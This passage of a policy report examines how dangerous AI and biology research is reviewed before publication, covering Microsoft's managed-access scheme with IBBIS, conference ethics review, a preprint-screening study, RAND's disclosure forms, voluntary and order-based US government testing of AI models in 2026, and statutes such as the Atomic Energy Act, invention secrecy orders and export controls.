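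The authors proposed giving the sensitive material to a third party, which would release it only to people it had checked. They worked out the details with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Its head, Piers Millett, told Science|Business that its top priority is to get every company that sells DNA to screen its customers and their orders. *Science* accepted the plan and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, as far as he knew, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

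By the end of the review, the authors had made more information public than they had first released. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who works at IBBIS, said the team added a lot back between the 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper. For each kind of data, the authors asked whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was with free tools. If not, they could publish it.

A few years earlier, another team had used AI to design 40,000 molecules with properties like those of nerve agents. The researchers published a warning but withheld the chemical structures because they thought them too dangerous. This protected the public, but outsiders had to take the finding largely on trust. By contrast, IBBIS holds the Paraphrase data, so a qualified sceptic can ask to see the evidence.

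### How IBBIS controls access

The authors sorted the restricted material into three tiers, starting with what they considered least useful to an attacker.

| Tier | Material | What it would save an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The altered protein sequences | The work of generating them |
| 2 | The sequences with their screening results | The work of generating and testing them |
| 3 | The code | The work of building the whole process |

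Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request. Alexanian said the designers borrowed from the checks that DNA companies make on customers, and focused on what should rule someone out. Applicants should usually succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and a post at a recognizable institution, or a good explanation for not having one.

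IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. Under the 1981 scheme, the NSA did not have to give reasons. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Depending on their wording, these terms may prevent someone who finds a mistake in the restricted data from publishing the proof.

Microsoft pays for the scheme through an endowment to IBBIS, which is meant to cover storage and reviews permanently. It has not disclosed the amount. If IBBIS ran out of money, either legitimate researchers would lose access or nobody would be guarding the data. The terms also let IBBIS declassify material when the risk subsides, and provide for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave no timetable for reconsidering the restrictions, so material could stay restricted just because nobody has reviewed it again.

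Neither organization appears to have published how many requests IBBIS has granted or refused. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the process is as easy for legitimate scientists as Alexanian hoped. Even a full count would not show how many attackers the scheme had deterred, since some would never apply.

IBBIS is also not fully independent of the research, since it receives Microsoft's endowment and Alexanian is one of the authors. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists other contributors who work for Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell DNA, and for RTX BBN, which makes screening software. A competitor that wanted the data to build better software would have to ask an organization that had collaborated with its rivals. There is no evidence that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but outsiders could check more easily if IBBIS published an annual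 count of refusals, with reasons.

It is unclear how much the restrictions improve safety. The team used open-source tools, so a skilled attacker could rebuild the process without asking anyone. The restrictions mainly hinder people who could use the finished data but not produce it. James Diggans, a co-author at Twist, told NPR that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse DNA orders may be close to zero. If he is right, the restrictions will rarely stop anyone, although a single success could justify them. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so it is also unclear how many would be poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins who praised the work, told NPR that testing them would be an important reality check but might violate weapons treaties.

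The clearest drawback was the delay. Wittmann said that after the first repairs and drafts, the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Diggans pointed out that the AI tools in the study were two years old by then. He would like someone to repeat the study every six months, which would be impossible if each review took so long. Wittmann and Alexanian both expect the next team to move faster because it can copy their arrangements. But Microsoft had little commercial reason to hurry, and a company racing a competitor to publish a new method would be much less willing to wait.

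Other developers could use a similar system for AI models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool. Anyone could use the safest tools, while users of the riskiest would have to document their projects and show that they have institutional oversight. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it, which it can't do once they have downloaded the weights.

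A small laboratory would find this harder than Microsoft did, because it may have no biosecurity expert and no money for an endowment. University promotion committees also reward researchers for publishing papers and open-source code, so an academic who restricts a tool may lose some credit. Journals could help by treating an approved access scheme as equivalent to open data, as *Science* in effect did.

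### Ethics review at machine learning conferences

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, first required authors to include a statement about the wider impact of their research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS also had ethics advisers look at some submissions, and rejected four on ethical grounds. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year, so such rejections were very rare. Ethical grounds can also include privacy or discrimination, so the four papers weren't necessarily security risks.

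NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist. By 2025 the checklist required authors to say whether they had discussed possible harms, and whether they had described safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" and explain why without automatic rejection. A dangerous paper could therefore satisfy the checklist if its authors were frank about the danger.

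Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all the 2020 papers and concluded that a conference needs to give authors better incentives, clearer guidance and more openness about how it uses the statements. The incentives are probably the hardest part, because authors probably risk more trouble from reviewers by describing a serious danger than by writing a few vague sentences about fairness. Authors have also finished their experiments by the time they submit, and may already have posted the paper.

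In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, made six recommendations meant to address both problems. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to make it normal to discuss them. It asked the heads of laboratories to review consequences earlier in a project and to commend researchers who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to assess authors' treatment of consequences during peer review and to set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

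The separate process makes sense because ordinary reviewers may lack the expertise to judge misuse, and a reviewer who likes a paper's mathematics may be reluctant to reject it for other reasons. But a conference would have to recruit suitable experts and get their opinions within a few weeks, whereas the Paraphrase authors took more than a year. In difficult cases, it could accept a paper's scientific claims and delay publishing the details, though that achieves little if a preprint already contains them.

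Researchers once seemed fairly willing to accept review. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, another leading venue, and 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Of these, 59% agreed that machine learning institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

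Zhang and colleagues defined publication review as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Someone could support that without wanting reviewers to have the power to stop a paper. Of the survey's respondents, 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Researchers might therefore resist managed access to weights less than cuts to a paper's text.

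The survey also gives some idea of which reviewers researchers would trust. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated their trust in non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations to act in the public interest above 2, on average. The Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military only 0.73, so a scheme like the NSA's would have struggled to win their trust.

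The researchers gave these answers seven years ago, during OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and three years before ChatGPT. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had less influential publication records. Some people's views may have hardened since, in either direction. A company scientist's support for review also matters less if the employer makes the decision.

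### How much sensitive work is already public?

Journals and conferences see only what authors send them, but anyone can read a preprint server. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much potentially dangerous biology research appears on bioRxiv, the field's main preprint server. Its staff check submissions quickly and don't make the detailed risk assessment that a journal might.

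Sharma and colleagues used a program to search the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of pathogens, laboratory techniques and policy terms, most of them from the 2024 federal policy and an international export control list. The search found 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. They ran the scoring three times with the criteria in different orders, and flagged any preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

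The model flagged 232 preprints.

| Group of criteria | Preprints flagged |
|---|---|
| Dual-use research of concern | 114 |
| Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | 142 |
| Sensitive details such as production methods | 53 |
| All three | 13 |

The 23% applies only to preprints that the keyword search had selected, which were a small part of bioRxiv. If the model had flagged the same proportion of all 2,361 selected preprints, the total would be about 548, or 1% of the original collection. This is a rough estimate, because the newest papers may be unusual and the search would miss a dangerous paper that used different words.

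The scores are not very reliable. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of GPT-4.1's 17 criteria reached 0.80, and only eight reached 0.67. The lowest alpha was 0.33, for details of how to synthesize something.

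The choice of model also made a large difference. GPT-4.1 gave the selected preprints an average score of 1.16 across all the criteria, but a second OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. A journal using GPT-4.1 might therefore send many more papers to experts than one using gpt-oss-120b. The researchers also scored 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had passed over and 500 random papers from a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Both groups scored close to zero, which shows that the method can recognize irrelevant papers, but not that it can separate dangerous virology from useful virology.

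Only human experts could settle that, and they have not yet checked the results on a large scale. One flagged preprint was about how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which health officials need to know. Sharma and colleagues say they measured whether sensitive information was present, not whether anyone could use it. They also looked only at titles and abstracts, so they may have missed hazardous instructions deep in a paper. The study is good evidence that authors post work on sensitive subjects without much review, but we can learn little from it about how much harm this does.

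There is some evidence that published papers can interest people who want to do harm. Atanda and colleagues report that al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. His group built a basic laboratory, but the literature did not give them a working weapon, and they never carried out the attack they were planning.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors tick a box to declare sensitive content, and that journals publish abstracts openly while limiting detailed methods to verified researchers. Neither change needs a new law. Public declarations would give attackers a list of papers to read, so servers would do better to show them only to reviewers. A server that became too strict would lose authors to other servers, just as journals lose them to preprint servers.

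### RAND's criteria for a disclosure decision

Atanda and colleagues designed a set of questions to help reviewers reach decisions about papers at RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies and whose research can produce hazardous information. They developed the questions from a literature search and interviews with RAND experts, then tried them on invented scenarios and real RAND projects. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

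A project leader fills in a ten-question form while writing the proposal. It covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be, and what benefits would be lost by restricting it. This usually takes less than half an hour, and a leader who expects no hazard can skip most of it. If the project goes ahead, the team fills in a second form, with 16 more detailed questions, within eight weeks of starting, or by the midpoint of a short project. The team fills in both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the research has produced something unexpected.

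In the longer form, the team scores four questions about the likelihood of misuse and four about its consequences, each from 1 to 5. The average scores for likelihood and consequences determine the project's place on a five-by-five grid, which puts it in one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | Recommended decision |
|---|---|
| Low | No restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous methods or data |
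| High | Share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 is in the intermediate group. RAND would publish the study's findings but leave out the method and any sensitive datasets. Managers start with the grid but also weigh the benefits the team has described.

Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is weakest for unlikely disasters. If misuse of a result would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of misuse means 1,000 expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 10. Both probabilities get the lowest likelihood score, so the two projects score the same on the grid even though the first is a hundred times as dangerous. Atanda and colleagues recommend estimating the expected harm directly in such cases, but researchers rarely have good evidence for probabilities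 that small.

The forms rely on researchers to recognize hazards in their own work, as did the NSF's 1980 clause for cryptography grants. RAND's managers can bring in an independent group of experts for difficult cases, but they don't have to, and someone inside the center still makes the final decision. A company could adopt the same procedure and still let commercial interests influence the result.

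The forms would still help with several problems that Google's authors faced. Researchers would know the questions before they started, the review would begin long before a conference deadline, and there would be a record if a manager overruled the scores. A private laboratory could adopt the forms now, whatever its source of funding, though it would have to rewrite the questions for subjects such as fraud or hacking.

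A journal could go further by requiring the completed forms with every sensitive manuscript. Its reviewers could then question the scores, and authors who had not done an assessment would have to do one or publish elsewhere. The editor would need to keep the forms confidential, because a good answer to "who could misuse this, and how?" may be more dangerous than the paper.

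## What does voluntary government review of AI models cover?

Since 2024, some AI companies have let federal officials test models before releasing them, though no federal law or grant condition requires it. This review happens earlier than a journal editor's, which begins only after the work on a paper is finished. The tests cover what a model can do, not whether its developer should publish the research behind it.

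### Tests at the Commerce Department

The testing began at a small center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the center in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI policy.

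The center's staff test models before and after release, mainly to see whether they can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. News Ghana also reports that specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

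The published descriptions of the agreements do not mention any power for the center to delay or stop a release. If a test finds a problem, the center's staff can tell the developer, alert other agencies and warn the public. The developer then decides what to change. The total of 40 assessments does not show how many found a serious danger, or whether any developer postponed a launch because of one.

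A public warning would put the most pressure on a developer, since customers and legislators could react to it. But in June 2026 a government directive curbed the center's public reports, according to Gizmodo, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped. The center also had no permanent head. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

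The center could use the money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Private investors put more than 28,000 times the center's budget into American AI in 2025. The center has also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

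### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. The White House drafted an executive order in response, and Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. He decided against it at the last moment because he thought it would hurt American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 2 June he signed an order that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in the abandoned draft.

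The signed version is Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 describes the review.

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and so count as a "covered frontier model".
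2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

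The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer. Trump's order sets no passing score and does not tell officials what to do about a model that worries them when the 30 days are over. A developer that disagrees with the NSA has no appeal like the one in the agency's 1981 scheme for cryptography papers. It also cannot sue under the order, which creates no enforceable rights.

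Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Just Security argues that Trump could not have created such a requirement by order anyway, because he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The disclaimer covers only that section of the order and doesn't remove officials' powers under other laws, such as export laws.

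*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, by researchers at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark matters more than the disclaimer. The government is now building a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need. So far it measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

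### What the companies saw in August

Officials had 60 days to design the framework, and on 4 August 2026 they went through it with staff from leading AI companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October.

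Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from unnamed people. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it applies only to American models that have state-of-the-art hacking abilities and are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt if an American company makes them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also warned that companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

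The exemption may be temporary. A week later, *Wired* reported that the White House planned to include open models once they matched the strongest closed ones, such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Russian technology site iXBT, which relayed the story in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), noted that officials had published neither a threshold nor a revised text. The plan makes some sense if open models trail closed ones, because officials would already have seen each new ability in a closed model. But if the gap is short, defenders would have little time to use what the officials had learned.

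The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities most worry the NSA. But neither reason justifies hiding which kinds of model the review covers, how long it lasts or what happens after a bad result. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on both left and right want the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview. A small company outside the process would have to guess whether its next model needed a review, while its largest competitors would know.

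OpenAI provides the clearest example of the framework in use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, so outsiders can't tell whether officials asked OpenAI to change anything or how many other developers have taken part.

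### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agrees to monitor its models, during training and use, for dangers in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and to stop the models from breaking into other people's systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator both check that these controls work.

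Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure problems are fixed. The government will not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

The accord is not a law. In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had agreed on "a protocol and path" for implementing it (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). But when the Associated Press wrote about the accord in November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

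The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. Arnold & Porter point out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. For instance, a court deciding whether a developer had been careless might consider what its competitors had promised to do.

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced in October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its findings should arrive around February 2027. Under its charter, the group will consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has also asked the President's science advisers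 to study three areas of risk, one of which is biosecurity and dual-use applications. That study could cover research as well as models, but nobody has proposed a rule on publication yet.

### A reviewed model and an unreviewed paper

Suppose a company invents a training method that makes models much better at finding software flaws. It submits its new model, and the NSA decides it is covered. Officials test the model for 30 days, and then trusted partners use it to repair their systems. On launch day, the company posts the code and a paper that explains the method.

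The order does not assign anyone to read that paper. Another laboratory could use the method to train a second model and release the weights, and under the framework as reported, it would not have to show them to anyone first. The review would have given defenders extra time to prepare for the first model, but it would not have slowed the spread of the method.

| Research output | Framework under the June order | Agreements with the center | September accord |
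|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Reviewed if it crosses the cyber threshold and the developer agrees | Tested if the developer supplies it | Company's own controls, checked by an auditor |
| Weights of an open American model | Reportedly exempt | Tested if the developer supplies them | Company's own controls, if it signed |
| Specialised model for designing viruses | Outside the cyber benchmark | Tested if the developer supplies it | Company's own controls, if it signed |
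| Paper on a training method | No review | No known review | No known review |
| Code or dataset | No review | No known review | No known review |

The exemption for open models is especially awkward for publication review. The framework covers closed models, which a company can withdraw if officials find a problem later, but not open models, whose weights it can't recall once they are published.

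The gap is narrower in practice for the largest companies, which keep their training methods secret and so may publish no methods paper for officials to miss. It is wider for universities and independent laboratories that routinely publish papers and code. It would also widen if companies became more open, as many critics of their secrecy want. A company's secrecy protects the public only incidentally, since the company can publish whenever that suits its business.

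### Would coordinated disclosure fill the gap?

A 2024 proposal covers findings as well as finished models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapts disclosure practice from computer security. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, discovers that an AI system can do something dangerous and reports the evidence to a "coordinator". The coordinator picks out the important reports and passes them to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare a response. Reporting could be voluntary, legally required, or a mixture of the two.

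The government has built something similar for ordinary software flaws. In Section 2 of the June order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to form a clearing house to look for software weaknesses, confirm them and coordinate repairs. In August the White House launched Gold Eagle to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, according to The Next Web. A hospital with a faulty program could benefit from either. But a researcher who has found a cheap way to train a model to write cyberattacks has a different kind of warning to give, and similar warnings might concern biology or fraud instead of software.

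Coordinated disclosure would help with some of these cases. A company, university or charity could submit a report regardless of who funded the work, and would not need a finished frontier model to test. Microsoft's team handled the flaw in DNA screening software in much the same way, but had to work out for itself whom to warn. A permanent coordinator would have saved it that work, and would help a small laboratory with no government contacts even more.

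The coordinator's job is to warn defenders, however, so the scheme would not amount to publication review. Unless the scheme required a delay after the report, a laboratory could submit its evidence and post the paper the next day. A fixed waiting period would solve this fairly easily. The National Science Foundation's cryptography clause of 1980 allowed the government 60 days, and a similar limit would give defenders some time without letting officials block a paper indefinitely by failing to answer.

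Two harder problems would remain. First, some hazardous results have no obvious defender. If a paper shows how to train any model for a tenth of the usual cost, the coordinator can't send out a patch. Conjecture and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep this sort of result private. Second, the scheme needs a coordinator that laboratories trust and that has enough staff to judge their reports. The Commerce Department's center would be a natural choice, but it would struggle to do the work on $10 million a year and without a permanent head. So coordinated disclosure would probably cover specific dangers with a known remedy, but do much less for general advances in method.

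### How free are companies to refuse?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary "in name only". Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* relies mainly on events in June 2026. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

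Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern later. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says the review is likely to be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out may attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

Government contracts add to the pressure. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Trump and the defence secretary outlined a six-month plan to stop using its products. The dispute was not about model review, and a federal judge called the label "Orwellian". But any company that sells to the government could see how much business it could lose over a disagreement.

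This is good evidence that officials can make a large company change its plans, but weaker evidence that they have a working licensing system. The export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay both came before officials had finished the framework, so neither shows how a review under it would go. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the action against Anthropic apparently resulted from Amazon reporting a way around the model's safeguards, and no formal test led to it. The legal basis for that action also looks uncertain, so another company might challenge a similar one in court. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit, partly because in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

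On the opposite reading, the review binds nobody. The order doesn't penalize companies for refusing, companies don't have to say whether they took part, and the public has no criteria for judging a developer that released a model against officials' advice. A company that makes open models can stay out under the framework's terms. So can a closed developer that decides its model isn't state-of-the-art, unless the NSA tells it otherwise. The center's agreements are no stronger, and some people prefer them that way. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, supports voluntary sharing with the center a few weeks before release because it fears that any compulsory checkpoint will become a political tool for whichever administration controls it.

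Both readings are right, but about different companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most capable closed models and a lot to lose, so they can hardly refuse review. A start-up with no government customers, or a laboratory that releases open weights, can ignore it. Unpublished criteria make matters worse for both groups, because a company under pressure to take part can't show that it has met the standard, and nobody can show that a company outside the process has fallen short.

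So far the pressure has also been about access to models. There is no public sign that officials have used it to delay a paper, dataset or code release. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June, but the export controls, as reported, did not stop its researchers from publishing a paper on how they trained the models.

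## What could a mandatory regime reach, and what limits it?

Officials can press a large company into submitting a model, but a laboratory with no federal money and no contracts to lose will review its papers only if it chooses to or the law requires it. Several American statutes already restrict private research, regardless of who funds it. Each is triggered by something different, such as the subject of the information, a patent application, a transfer abroad or the possession of a dangerous organism. The trigger largely determines whether a law can cover an AI paper, and the First Amendment limits how far Congress could extend any of these laws.

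### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, has the widest trigger. It covers "Restricted Data", meaning all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Under what lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine, such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government has declassified it. This applies even to a private citizen who has never seen a government file.

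Ordinary classification, by contrast, requires an official to decide that a particular piece of information is secret. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quoted President Carter's order, which barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information unless the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current rules likewise cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official can't classify a paper that a company wrote about its own training method.

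Under the Atomic Energy Act, people who disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help another country face up to ten years in prison. Those who intend such harm can face life in prison. The government can also ask a court to stop a publication. Officials have rarely applied the Act to wholly private work, but in 2001 the Energy Department used it to classify parts of SILEX, a private Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium.

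Restricted Data could also include details of a nuclear bomb that an AI model worked out from public papers, but it would not include a paper on a new training method, however dangerous the method. Congress could create a similar category for AI, but a definition broad enough to include the dangerous papers would include much of the field. The physics of bomb design has few civilian uses, whereas a method that makes a model better at finding software flaws may also make it better at writing ordinary programs.

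### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 takes effect only when someone applies for a patent. The Patent and Trademark Office shows applications in sensitive fields to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and cannot grant the patent. Davida received such an order in 1978. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that an order can cover an application that a private person or company produced without government support and owns entirely. The mildest orders only restrict exports, while the strictest treat the application as classified.

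A secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it each time it finds that the national interest still requires it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the text of the law on CustomsMobile. Inventors can also claim compensation, but the House committee called that right "more illusory than real". The committee heard of 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. In 2015 two inventors settled a claim against the Air Force for $63,000.

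The Patent Office reported 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. That is more than the Cold War high of 6,149 that the House committee gave for 1958. Agencies obtained 356 new orders in 2024 and lifted 40. The total seems to have reached 6,543 in fiscal year 2025, but the evidence is weaker. It comes from *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, and *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an anonymous web page that is dated 2024 but gives figures for 2025. The page's count of 102 new orders and 30 lifted does exactly match the increase from the official 2024 total.

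Few of these orders bind private inventors, whom officials call "John Does". Most of the others cover work that already has some connection to the government. The Patent Office counted 25 John Doe orders in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024, and the video gives 18 for 2025.

The main gap for AI research is that nobody has to apply for a patent. The House committee said that private inventors can present a discovery to the public without owning it, or seek a patent and risk losing control of the idea. AI researchers often post their results as soon as they finish, and companies can protect a method by keeping it secret. A secrecy order also does little once an invention is public, and Patent Office staff would try to talk an agency out of requesting one in that case.

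The committee's report shows why a government might worry more about a text than about a product. During the Second World War the Navy had a paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to analyse and make it within a reasonable time. He said a patent application for the paint would deserve a secrecy order because it "tells the complete story". A closed AI model and the paper explaining how to train it differ in much the same way.

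Secrecy orders can also remain in force after the reason for them has gone. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. A delay of nearly four and a half years would be long in AI, where a method may be obsolete within months.

### Export controls and the exclusion for published work

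The Commerce Department's export regulations restrict the transfer of listed goods, software and technology to other countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The rules apply to everyone, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

The Commerce Department's export controls exclude two kinds of information that matter for publication review. The first is information already published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The second is the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. This exclusion covers scientists at companies as well as universities, provided the company has agreed to let its scientists publish. The State Department's separate rules on military technology also exempt public information, but their exclusion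 for fundamental research applies only to American universities.

Under export controls, a company may need a licence to send a secret, listed technology to one foreign partner, but it usually needs none to publish the same information worldwide. That exemption makes some sense if the aim is to stop selective transfers to rivals, but it means export controls cannot serve as a general system for reviewing papers.

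In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export control on model weights. It required a licence to send certain weights to most countries if the developer had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train the model. This rule, too, exempted any model whose weights the public could download, as well as closed models less capable than the best open one. Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

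Officials can narrow the exclusion for published work. In 2020 the Commerce Department made an exception for computer files that let a machine produce the frame or receiver of a gun, which need a licence even after someone has posted them online. A user can run weights, like those files, without understanding how they work. A similar exception for weights would be much easier to defend than one for research papers.

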